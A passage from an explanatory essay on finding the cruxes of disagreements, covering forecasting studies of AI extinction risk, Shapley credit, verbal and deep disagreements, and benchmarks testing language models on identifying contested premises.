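| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% / 1.15% | 0.6% less |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% / 2% | 2.04% / 0.00% | 2.1% less |
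| Superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 0% / 0.45% | No change |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% less |
| World economic output grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 8.93% / 0.02% | 5.3% more |

The two camps' top questions largely differed. The concerned group cared most about progress in making AI safe, and the sceptics about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power. For each camp, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. That may be sensible to watch, but it is an odd crux because it doesn't identify what would have persuaded them.

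Disagreement about a premise can hide part of a disagreement about the conclusion, as the question about the five researchers shows. Riley, a concerned participant, gave a 20% chance that the researchers would stop being worried, and Riley's 30% estimate of catastrophe would fall to 15% if they did. Claire, a sceptic whose estimate was close to zero, gave it a 1% chance and wouldn't change that estimate either way. If Riley shared Claire's view that the researchers would almost certainly stay worried, Riley's estimate of catastrophe would rise to nearly 34%, widening the gap between them.

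The last question in the table, about rapid growth, is the most contested, and the concerned group found it more informative than any other. Ten of the 22 participants said rapid growth would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought that an AI system able to produce such growth must be under control, while others thought it would be powerful enough to be dangerous. The question about slower growth in the US, a common topic in debates about AI, was uninformative to the median person in each camp.

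These rankings are rough. When the researchers resampled their participants to see how much the order depended on who took part, only a few questions reliably kept their places. They also asked about METR's findings twice, and the concerned group's median probability was 40% when people spent ten minutes on the question and 25% when they spent an hour. All these forecasts date from 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and the same people might answer very differently now. The participants also chose from questions that would be settled within seven years, which may be too soon to learn much about 2100.

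Changing the conclusion in dispute reduced the disagreement far more than any of the cruxes did. When asked how likely AI was to cause one of several very bad outcomes, including a collapse in human wellbeing, in the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the original gap was about timing, since the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the following centuries.

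### Finding more informative questions

Better questions might have done more. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find some by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person to name events that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening and that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. A conditional tree arranges such events in branches, so that the chance of each can depend on what happened earlier.

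The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how much the answers would change their minds, and did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison had a higher value of information (VOI) than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among those with answers between 2050 and 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

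The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, was worth 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. But popular questions are a weak comparison, because people may follow a question about AI out of interest, without thinking it has much bearing on extinction. Only eight people rated the questions, so a few unusual forecasters could have changed the averages considerably. VOI is about one person's uncertainty, so the study doesn't show that interviews find questions that bring opponents closer to agreement.

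In its summary of the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests a more general reason why the gap persisted. If two people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would do much to reduce their disagreement, or they would already disagree less. This is plausible for questions whose answers they could have looked up, but not for questions about the future. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves give a hypothetical example in which Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, and nearly all of the difference comes from whether they expect explosive economic growth by 2030. Once 2030 arrives, they will be less than one point apart. A large gap can depend on one premise, but it can also come from many small differences.

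### Ten small disagreements

Suppose Amir and Beth's school is building a sports hall, and two of its staff, Nadia and Owen, are guessing whether it will open in September. Ten independent things have to go right for it to open on time. Nadia gives each a 0.95 chance and Owen gives each 0.85. Nadia's credence that the hall will open on time is therefore 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and Owen's is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

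Nadia and Owen are 40 percentage points apart on whether the hall will open on time, though they differ only a little on each of the ten premises. If Nadia persuades Owen to accept her figure for the roof, his estimate will rise only to 22%. She would have to persuade him on nine of the ten premises before he thought the hall more likely than not to open on time. If they learned that the roof was definitely finished, Nadia would be at 63% and Owen at 23%, still 40 points apart.

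A flip test would be misleading here. If any one of the ten things goes wrong, the hall won't open on time, so Nadia's conclusion depends on all ten premises. But Owen also thinks each of them will probably go right, so he and Nadia don't clearly disagree about any of them. Gregory Lewis's claim that cruxes are rare looks right for disputes like this one.

All this assumes the ten premises are independent. If they aren't, Tyre's point about lopsided lists applies. Owen may give every premise 0.85 because he once found this builder unreliable. If so, one good reference could change all of those numbers at once.

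### Sharing out the credit

If Nadia persuades Owen point by point, the roof's contribution to his credence depends on when they discuss it. If they settle it first, his credence rises from 19.7% to 22.0%, or 2.3 points. If they settle it last, the same agreement raises it from 53.6% to 59.9%, or 6.3 points. By then the other nine obstacles have mostly gone, so resolving his doubts about the roof has more effect.

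The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation without choosing an order. Applied to premises, it averages how much each one adds across every possible order. Since the ten premises are alike, each gets 4.0 of the 40 points.

The calculation is more useful when the premises differ. Suppose the hall now needs only planning permission and funding. Nadia gives these chances of 90% and 80%, and Owen gives them 30% and 60%, so her credence that the hall will open is 72% and his is 18%.

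| Order | Owen's credence | Gain from planning | Gain from funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, then funding | 18% → 54% → 72% | 36 points | 18 points |
| Funding, then planning | 18% → 24% → 72% | 48 points | 6 points |
| Average | | 42 points | 12 points |

Planning permission therefore accounts for 42 of the 54 points between them. The same method treats Priya's eight reasons for moving to Leeds more fairly than hindsight does, since any of them could have been the fourth that Tom refuted. Averaging over all the orders in which he could have refuted them gives each reason an eighth of the credit, whereas flipping them one at a time gives none of them any credit.

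However, someone has to say what they would believe under every combination of premises, which means four combinations for two premises and 1,024 for ten. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts on combinations of events, so we can't tell from their data whether the ten best cruxes together would close half the gap or hardly more than the best one alone.

Shapley credit also depends on how finely people divide their premises. If Nadia and Owen split planning permission into four equally doubtful steps, leaving their overall credences unchanged, each step gets 10.7 points and funding moves into first place with 11.2.

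## Disagreements about words, weights and standards of evidence

Nadia and Owen will know in September who was right about the sports hall. Other disputes would continue even if both people knew every relevant fact, because they use a word differently or give the same considerations different weights. People may also accept different kinds of evidence, so what one person considers proof doesn't persuade the other. If someone names a factual premise as the crux of such a dispute, the parties will investigate something that won't settle it.

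### Words

Suppose the head of Amir and Beth's school told parents, "No family has complained to me about the uniform." This was true, but only because she had told her secretary to deal with the complaints. Beth says that the head lied, and Amir disagrees. They both accept that the head knew about the complaints, so their dispute doesn't depend on whether she knew, although another governor suggests that it does.

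People who disagree about a conclusion may be having a verbal dispute, which the philosopher Chalmers defines in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) as a dispute that arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some term. He borrows the classic example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. The disagreement ends once people separate the two meanings.

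People often can't define the words they use, so Chalmers offers a test that doesn't need definitions, called the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed term, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where the disagreement is part of the original dispute and isn't itself verbal.
3. If they find one, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can discuss the new sentence. If they can't, it probably was.

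Roughly, a disagreement over the new sentence is part of the disagreement over the old one if agreeing that the new sentence is true would lead reasonable parties to agree that the old one is true, and agreeing that it is false would lead them to agree that the old one is false. This is very close to the definition of a double crux, so in effect the method looks for a double crux that doesn't contain the disputed word.

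Once Amir and Beth stop using the word "lie", they find they agree that the head's words were literally true and that she wanted parents to believe nobody had complained. If they also agree about how wrong this was and what she should do now, they differ only about whether "lying" covers misleading people with a true statement, and they can look that up in a dictionary or drop it.

But Amir might think that a misleading truth is less serious than a falsehood, because parents could have asked a further question, and so want a quiet word with the head. Beth might think that what the head did was just as bad as stating a falsehood, and want a public apology. They would then have a moral disagreement that they can state without the word "lie" and examine in other cases, such as a man who sells a car by saying truthfully that it passed its last inspection, without mentioning that it has crashed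 since.

Chalmers has a shortcut for disputes of the form "What is X?" Say one philosopher thinks freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another thinks it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They call these freedom₁ and freedom₂, stop using "freedom", and see what they still disagree about. They might disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which would be a real dispute. If they instead agree about how much responsibility goes with each kind of freedom, they were arguing about the word. Different pairs of philosophers can get different results, so nobody can say that the free will debate as a whole is verbal.

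The method runs into trouble with very basic terms. A Kantian and a consequentialist may agree on every non-moral fact about an action and disagree about whether it is right. If they ban "right", they will restate the dispute using "ought", and if they ban "ought" too, they soon have no words left in which to disagree. Chalmers says that they have then reached bedrock, a dispute involving a concept so basic that no simpler terms can clarify it. He doesn't conclude that moral disputes are verbal. He thinks that "conscious" may be another such basic term, but says that people can rarely claim to have reached bedrock. If two people agree about everything else to do with an object and disagree only about whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car".

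A verbal dispute and a bedrock dispute are hard to tell apart because in both, the parties can't find another sentence to disagree about. Chalmers accepts that they must then decide on other grounds which kind they have. His best clue is what depends on the answer. Nothing depends on whether the man goes round the squirrel, but whether the head ought to apologise affects what the governors will ask her to do.

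Even this clue can mislead, because a verbal question sometimes has practical consequences. In HKU's tutorial *Verbal disputes*, one teacher calls Cindy the best student because she has the highest average, and another prefers Betty, who has the most A grades. They could accept both definitions, but if the school has only one prize to award, they have to choose between them by asking what the prize is for. Similarly, if the head's contract requires her to resign if she lies to parents, the governors can't just drop the word "lie".

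### People who only seem to agree

Words can also hide a disagreement. Amir and Beth might both vote for an "affordable" uniform even though Amir means £200 and Beth means £50. They wouldn't look for a crux, because they wouldn't know that they disagreed.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, tested whether language models notice such cases. In their opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some code, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old system written in the programming language Lua, but the engineer spends the week preparing for its successor, PyTorch.

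The usual signs of disagreement, such as hedging or contradiction, are missing from a conversation like this. Liu and colleagues therefore had models read the conversation and write multiple-choice questions, which each participant answered separately. If two people choose different answers, they disagree, and no model has to judge whether they do. For the vote on uniforms, a good question would be "What is the most that a uniform should cost?"

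To measure how many disagreements a model misses, they needed conversations in which they already knew what the disagreements were. They had GPT-5.4 invent pairs of colleagues with planted disagreements, and then write conversations in which the colleagues never discussed them. Another model, which knew each colleague's private views, answered the questions on their behalf. The test set has 300 conversations and five types of disagreement. Liu and colleagues describe the definitional type as one in which people use the same term for different things. The glosses on the other four below follow their names, and all the examples are about uniforms:

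- Definitional: whether "uniform" means a blazer and tie or a plain jumper.
- Criterial, about the standard for judging something: whether the uniform has succeeded if attendance rises.
- Scopal, about how much something covers: whether the rules apply to sports kit.
- Presuppositional, about what people take for granted: whether the school will help poorer families to pay.
- Procedural, about how to carry something out: whether teachers or office staff will check the uniforms.

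Liu and colleagues required every conversation in their test set to include at least one definitional disagreement, but only 24.2% of the planted disagreements were definitional. This share reflects their design, so it doesn't measure how common definitional disagreements are at work. Because most of the planted disagreements were of other kinds, a model can't do well on the test just by spotting ambiguous words, and methods that relied on this did much worse than the questions.

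In the table, recall is the percentage of planted disagreements that a model found. Precision is roughly the percentage of its questions that revealed one.

| Model | Recall when asked to list disagreements | Recall with questions | Precision with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 | 57.7 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.0 | 47.8 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.2 | 43.6 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4 | 40.4 | 46.5 |
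| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.1 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.1 | 39.8 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 29.5 | 38.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.5 | 34.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7 | 23.3 | 37.5 |
| IoA-Prober-8B (Qwen3-8B after training) | | 53.9 | 50.5 |

Every model found more disagreements by writing questions than by listing the disagreements directly. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage, since it also wrote the conversations and judged which questions counted. The last row shows a small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task. Training raised its recall most for criterial (41.1 percentage points), presuppositional (39.7) and procedural (34.3) disagreements, and less for definitional and scopal ones.

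The models mostly lacked information. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B information about what each participant privately wanted, assumed and thought, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 28.0 to 76.4. GPT-5.4 scored 49.5 without the private information.

Liu and colleagues tested three models on 18 real working meetings with 43 participants, who answered the models' questions without knowing which model had written them. When their answers differed, the participants judged whether the difference was a genuine disagreement that nobody had voiced. The trained model found 2.89 of these disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for Qwen3-8B. Some of them may not have existed during the meeting, because a question can prompt people to form new opinions.

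A hidden disagreement is contested by definition, but the conclusion may not depend on it, and the meeting study didn't test whether any of the disagreements would have changed a decision. An experiment with teams of AI agents suggests that some matter. On HiddenBench, a set of problems for groups of agents, ordinary discussion produced the right answer 24.6% of the time. Telling the agents to reconsider whether they still disagreed raised this only to 26.2%, but giving them the trained model's questions raised it to 35.4%.

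### Weights

Two people can agree on the facts and on what the words mean but weigh the facts differently. The best-known attempt to deal with such a dispute, by the psychologist Hammond and his colleague Adelman, concerned police bullets. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes their approach.

In 1974 the police in Denver, Colorado, decided that their round-nosed bullets too often left a person able to shoot back. The police chief recommended hollow-point bullets, saying they flatten on impact and so stop people more effectively, penetrate less and are less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which cause worse injuries. There were public hearings, and both sides appealed to ballistics experts.

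The argument over which bullet the police should adopt combined two questions, what each bullet does and what a police bullet ought to do, and people on both sides answered them together. In Hammond and Adelman's view, policymakers were judging ballistics without being qualified to, and ballistics experts were making policy badly.

Hammond and Adelman separated the two parts. They first learned from the policymakers that three features of a bullet mattered: how well it stops someone from returning fire, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each feature, which they could do without saying which one the police should use. Finally, Hammond and Adelman weighted the three features equally and combined the weights with the ratings. They identified a bullet that was more effective at stopping people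 than the standard one, and less likely to injure them seriously or endanger bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it.

The new bullet was better than the old one on all three features, so it would have been the better choice under any weights. The crux was therefore not how much weight to give the safety of police officers against everyone else's, although the hearings might have suggested it was. One bullet could be better on all three features because stopping power depends largely on the width of the entry wound, while the danger to bystanders depends largely on how far the bullet penetrates.

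Weights could still have affected the choice between the new bullet and other alternatives. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders varied together almost perfectly. Weighting the three features equally therefore gave about two-thirds of the weight to what was nearly a single feature. Someone who cared mainly about protecting officers could reasonably have objected to this.

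Amir and Beth can use the same procedure to test whether their dispute is about weights. Suppose they agree to rate three policies from 0 to 10 on how well each policy hides class differences and how well it keeps costs down. Amir gives the first criterion 70% of the weight, and Beth gives it 40%.

| Policy | Class | Cost | Amir's total | Beth's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branded uniform | 7 | 3 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
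| No uniform | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Plain uniform from any shop | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.6 |

Amir prefers the branded uniform to no uniform and Beth doesn't, although they agree on every rating. To check that their weights cause the disagreement, each can recalculate with the other's weights. Amir then prefers no uniform and Beth prefers the branded one. The branded uniform scores higher only if class gets more than 62.5% of the weight, so they disagree about whether class should get more than that.

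They may not need to settle the weights, though. Both prefer the plain uniform, which ranks first for anyone who gives class between a third and four-fifths of the weight. When a dispute is about weights, looking for another option may be more productive than trying to change the other person's values.

Weights mean little unless the parties also agree on the scales. If ten points on cost represent £50, Beth's 60% looks excessive, but if they represent £500, it may be modest. People may also misreport their weights, as the participants choosing between schools often did. Hammond's earlier work inferred weights from people's judgments instead. In a study from the 1950s, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. Hammond used half the patients to work out how much weight each clinician gave to four features of the test. He then predicted each clinician's estimates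 for the other half, and the median correlation between predictions and estimates was 0.85. The clinicians used different features, and some relied on ones that were no guide to intelligence. Amir and Beth could each rate a few dozen imaginary uniform policies, and then work out their weights from the ratings.

### Standards of evidence

Suppose another governor, a retired headmaster called Gordon, disagrees with Beth about whether uniforms improve behaviour. He would drop uniforms if they didn't improve it, and this time she would accept them if they did, so they have a double crux. Beth proposes a trial in 100 schools. Gordon answers that no trial could outweigh what he saw in 30 years in schools. They have found the premise that matters but still can't make progress, because they don't agree on how to investigate it.

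The test here is to describe a possible result before anyone has collected the data, and ask both people how much it would change their credence. If Gordon says he would ignore a trial that counted only exclusions, Beth can suggest measuring something else. If no trial could change his mind, they should instead discuss what trials and experience can show.

Beth and Gordon at least share enough to discuss this. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), Fogelin argues that some people don't. He begins with ordinary arguments. A driver says he is taking a certain road so he can pick up the fish last. His passenger replies that they should go to the supermarket last, or the ice cream will melt. Her reply works because they both know the local roads and want fresh fish and frozen ice cream, though neither needs to say so. People who argue also need a shared way of settling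 disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up, but there would be no point in arguing with a fan who refused to trust any record book.

Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between the background propositions that people normally rely on when they argue. A disagreement isn't deep just because it is heated, or because somebody is too stubborn to resolve it. In a deep disagreement, both people may be unbiased, consistent and careful. They may answer every ordinary criticism and agree on all the facts, and still disagree. Fogelin says that argument in such cases is impossible, not just unlikely to succeed, because the conditions for it don't exist, which leaves only persuasion.

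One of Fogelin's examples is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents say that quotas are unfair because they help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters reply that white people as a group discriminated against black people as a group, so the second group has a claim against the first. The two sides could agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about quotas, because opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too. Fogelin sees no way of deciding between these assumptions.

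He has identified a good candidate for the crux, since the two sides disagree about whether groups can have moral claims and each side's argument depends on its answer. But he thinks finding it doesn't help, because such a proposition usually belongs to a whole system of beliefs and ways of living that support one another. For example, someone who believes that a fetus is a person may hold this as part of a religious tradition based on revelation. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees that some disagreements are too deep for reason to resolve, but thinks they can concern a single proposition. If so, two people could state their crux precisely and still have no rational way to settle it.

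The first main reply came from Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*. He points out that people on both sides of the debates about abortion and quotas do argue, some of them very well. He also thinks Fogelin gets the order wrong, because people can create the common ground they need to settle a question while they argue, by finding hidden weaknesses in their own views and hidden strengths in their opponents'. Lugg conceded that nobody could yet resolve the dispute over quotas, but he thought it had already moved noticeably towards a position that both sides could accept. He gave no evidence for this, and his general claim is that agreement is possible, not that it is likely.

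Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that two people can also resolve a disagreement rationally if both suspend judgement. On this view, someone who sees that neither side can support its assumption about groups should suspend judgement about both assumptions. This may be reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a university should adopt quotas. Turner and Wright separate two claims that Fogelin conflates: that argument can't resolve some disputes, and that no rational means can. Fogelin could be right about the first, more modest claim and wrong about the second.

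Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, goes further and denies that people need a shared framework of beliefs to argue productively. Fogelin allows that people can argue well or badly even in a deep disagreement, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that such disagreements lack the conditions for argument.

His own example also seems less hopeless than he suggests, because people can examine the assumption about groups in cases that don't involve race. Most people think a country still owes its debts after everyone who voted for the borrowing has died. An opponent of quotas who agrees has accepted that a group can have obligations its present members did nothing to incur. They would then need to explain why those obligations can include debts to a bank but not compensation for discrimination.

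## How well language models find the crux of a question or dispute

A listener might have helped Beth and Gordon realise sooner that they disagreed about evidence. A language model could fill that role, provided it can identify a premise that the two sides dispute and the conclusion depends on. Most tests of language models cover only one of these properties. They range from multiple-choice exam questions to open tasks, where the model writes the crux itself and researchers need a way to score it.

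### Exam questions

In some LSAT questions, test takers must identify the point at issue between two speakers. In an example from LawHub's *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions 1*, Laird says that pure research gives us technologies that save lives, but its role in expanding our knowledge is even more worthwhile. Kim replies that saving lives counts most of all. The correct answer, out of five, is that they disagree about whether pure research "has its most valuable achievements in medical applications".

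The worked answer in 7Sage's *LSAT 120* relies on Kim accepting this statement and Laird rejecting it. A tempting wrong answer is that they disagree about whether pure research has any value apart from saving lives. Laird thinks it does, but Kim never denies it.

A model that answers correctly has found a contested claim, in this case one about values, but hasn't shown that anything else depends on it. Laird and Kim might both vote for pure research if they sat on a funding committee, Laird for the ideas and Kim for the medicines.

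Other LSAT questions ask which unstated assumption an argument requires. In an example from LawHub's *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions 7*, lava dammed a river about two million years ago, forming a lake that lasted half a million years. Researchers found the bones of an early human ancestor in the lake-bottom sediments. The author concludes that human ancestors lived in the area between two million and one and a half million years ago.

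The usual method is the negation test, which LSAT Lab's *Logical Reasoning* teaches. It is to suppose that each option is false and choose the one whose falsity breaks the argument. One option is that the lake contained fish that the ancestors could have eaten. If it didn't, the bones would be just as old. Another is that the bones were already in the sediments when the lake dried up. If they weren't, their owner could have lived much later, so the argument requires this assumption.

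An assumption can be enough to establish a conclusion without being required by the argument. Another question on the same page concerns critics who say that writing rhymed, metered poetry is a politically conservative act. The author replies that Molly Peacock and Marilyn Hacker write such poetry and are progressives. The conclusion follows if no progressive can ever perform a conservative act, but the argument doesn't require that. Some progressives might occasionally do something conservative even if these two don't when they write a sonnet. LSAT Lab warns that answer options like this are a common trap. The same trap exists in real disputes, where refuting the sweeping principle may leave the other person's view intact.

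The negation test applies the flip test to an argument instead of a person. *MetaLogic* (2022) uses the example of an exam question in which a study finds less gum disease among people who face their problems than among people who refuse to think about them. Since stress can weaken the immune system, the argument's author concludes that a weakened immune system causes or aggravates some gum disease. This inference depends on the assumption that refusing to think about a problem adds to stress. If it doesn't, the study no longer supports the conclusion, but a dentist who believes the conclusion because of other research will still believe it.

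*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) collected 6,138 questions from the LSAT and from the GMAT, a business school admission test. Of the 1,000 questions it labelled by type, 11.4% ask for a required assumption and 3.0% ask for the point in dispute. The best model got 65% right overall, about the same as a small group of graduate students. But on 440 of the 1,000 questions, at least one model consistently chose the right answer after seeing only the options, without the argument.

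A year later, the best system in *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (2021) scored 76.3% on required assumptions and 80.0% on disputes. These scores are now out of date. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models the April 2025 LSAT, which was too recent to be in their training data. The six larger models got between 92% and 100% of its 50 logical reasoning questions right, and the two small models got about half right.

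Ku doesn't break the results down by question type, but one can estimate GPT-5's minimum accuracy on questions about required assumptions. GPT-5 missed about six of 633 older logical reasoning questions. If questions about required assumptions are as common there as in ReClor, there were about 72 of them, so GPT-5 got more than 90% of them right even if all its mistakes were among them. Questions about disputes are too rare for the same argument to work.

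It is less clear whether the models distinguish necessary assumptions from sufficient ones. One question in Ku's test describes a researcher who denies that Massachusetts issued the first paper currency outside China, because New France had already paid its soldiers in playing cards. The question is what would make this conclusion follow, so it concerns a sufficient assumption. DeepSeek-R1 and Ku both label it a necessary assumption question. The mistake did not lead to a wrong answer, because the correct assumption, that the cards were made of paper, is both necessary and sufficient.

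Many other logic tests also no longer distinguish between the strongest models. According to *HyperLogic* (2026), three leading models scored within three points of one another on five of seven existing benchmarks. Exam questions also leave out much of the work of finding a crux, because the question writer has already reduced the dispute to a short paragraph and included the crux in a list of options.

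### Spotting a false premise

A model can also look for premises that are wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested this with the Premise Critique Benchmark, 1,200 maths problems with planted errors. In one problem, half of a library's 50 books are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but a later sentence gives the German share as 20%. The library has 20 Spanish books if the first figure is right and 15 if the second is, so a model ought to point out the contradiction.

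Without a hint, the 15 models that Li and colleagues tested reported between 4.0% and 40.5% of the errors in the premises. When told to check the premises, they reported between 53.5% and 77.9%. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 4.0% to 74.2%, so it could find most of the errors but rarely mentioned them unasked. In their reasoning, some models identified an inconsistency that they left out of their answer.

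All 15 models are now old, but newer ones can have similar trouble. In one test from *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 18 of 20 valid problems and rejected none of the 20 flawed versions. When the researchers explicitly stated a rule that the original wording had only implied, the model solved all 20 valid problems but rejected only five of the flawed ones.

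A model could do well on such a test without being able to find cruxes, because a premise can be false without the conclusion depending on it. In a quarter of Li and colleagues' problems, the error is in the worked solution to one question, and the model then has to answer a different question that doesn't target the error. It gets credit for reporting the error whether or not its own answer depends on it. Similarly, a model might tell Amir that he has the wrong century for the first school uniforms, but the correction wouldn't change his vote.

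A conclusion can also depend on a true premise. The number of Spanish books depends on half the books being in English, but a model gets no credit for noticing this because the premise is true. Someone who wants to know what a conclusion depends on needs the true premises as well as the false ones.

### Rebuilding moral arguments

An obvious way to get all the premises is to ask a model to write out the argument in full. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, using arguments from three articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A language model extracted the arguments, and an expert reviewer rejected about a third of them, for example because the premises didn't support the conclusion. The models being tested then had to recover either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. Most versions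 of the task also included the relevant passage.

Twelve models got F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51 when another model compared their answers with the reference answers. A score of 1 would mean that a model found everything on the reference list and added nothing. On average, the models scored about 0.08 higher at recovering premises than conclusions.

Kierans and colleagues read Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning and found that the model was losing points for how it presented its answers. It often listed several conclusions when the reference had one, and sometimes its conclusion was more general than the reference's. It also split claims such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" in two, which could get no credit because the judge compared each half separately with the whole claim. The team had suspected that the models might be refusing to engage with moral theories they had learned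 to resist, but found no sign of this in Claude's reasoning.

In follow-up experiments with five newer models, they changed the instructions. The biggest improvement came from telling a model how many premises to find:

| Model | F1 when asked for all the premises | F1 when told how many there are | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.488 | 0.665 | 0.177 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.519 | 0.679 | 0.160 |
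| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.510 | 0.662 | 0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.461 | 0.604 | 0.143 |

A short explanation of what counts as an argument also helped most of the models. With the best instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. These scores overstate the models' performance, because Kierans and colleagues chose the instructions after seeing the results. With one fixed set of instructions for all the models, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

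They conclude that much of the original shortfall came from the task's format and framing. That seems right for the split claims, but telling a model the number of premises also gives it part of the answer. Reconstructing an argument includes deciding which premises it needs, so a model that lists three extra ones has made a mistake. Amir and Beth couldn't tell a model the number, because they don't know how many premises their arguments have.

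The reference answers don't always get it right themselves. One of them concerns an imaginary machine that would give you a life of perfect pleasure, cut off from reality:

- If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine.
- It is not irrational to refuse it.
- Refusing is rational because things like real friendship are valuable apart from the pleasure they produce.
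- Therefore, pleasure is not the only thing that is valuable in itself.

The first two premises are enough for the conclusion, and the third nearly restates it. A model that gave only the first two would have found a minimal support set, but it would have missed one of the three reference premises, so its F1 score would be 0.8.

Some of the successes may come from memory. When Kierans and colleagues gave models only the premises, without the passage, the models often recovered the conclusion better than before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by between 0.13 and 0.27. The models probably knew these famous arguments from training, but they are unlikely to know Amir's.

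The study is also small and has no human scores for comparison, so it is hard to say whether 0.58 is good. The judging model agreed only moderately with a human rater (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Even a perfect reconstruction would not identify the crux. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters could reject either of the first two premises about the machine, and the argument doesn't show which.

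### Finding what divides a crowd

When a dispute has real participants, a model can look for the premises on which they differ. Talk to the City (T3C) uses language models to summarise large numbers of comments, such as interviews or survey responses. It normally puts the most common opinions first, but *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype that looks for the most divisive ones.

The tool first sorts the comments into topics and extracts each speaker's claims. For each topic, a model then writes a new statement, the "crux claim", that would best split the speakers into those who agree and those who disagree. It also assigns each speaker to a side and explains why. Users can sort the statements by how many speakers took a side. A "controversy matrix" compares the statements in pairs, and a pair scores highly if many speakers agree with one statement and disagree with the other.

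The developers wanted statements that determine which side of a debate a speaker ends up on, but the prompt only asks for a statement that divides people. Suppose 30 parents comment on school uniforms, and 15 think uniforms improve exam results while 15 think they don't. That statement divides them evenly even if no parent would change their mind about uniforms after learning the truth about exam results. Now suppose 26 parents agree that uniforms are expensive and four disagree. The split is lopsided, but if those four support uniforms only because they think uniforms are cheap, the statement is a crux for all four.

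A search for the claim that best divides the two sides can also return the disputed conclusion itself. In a debate about school uniforms, for example, the claim that pupils should wear them divides supporters from opponents better than any other. When the developers tried the prototype on essays about the future of AI, one of the crux claims it produced was that people should pursue AI aggressively despite the risks, which is close to the conclusion in dispute in many of the essays.

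The model can also misidentify which side a person is on. It recorded the researcher Katja Grace as believing that work on making AI more capable is crucial for learning how to make it safe, but she had mentioned this view in a list of other people's opinions that her essay addressed. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of hidden disagreements by having participants answer the questions themselves. The developers of Talk to the City could do the same, and also ask each person whether changing their mind about the statement would change their conclusion.

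### CruxBench: questions that move a market

CruxBench, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues, measures how much the answer to a model's question changes people's beliefs, regardless of who disagrees with whom. The beliefs come from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. If a bet that pays $1 when an event happens costs 24 cents, the price implies a 24% chance of the event.

They started with 108,101 markets and cut these down to 293. They left out sports, cryptocurrency and weather, along with markets that had too little trading or whose outcome was already nearly certain. Each remaining market supplied one "ultimate question", such as whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. The test then had four steps:

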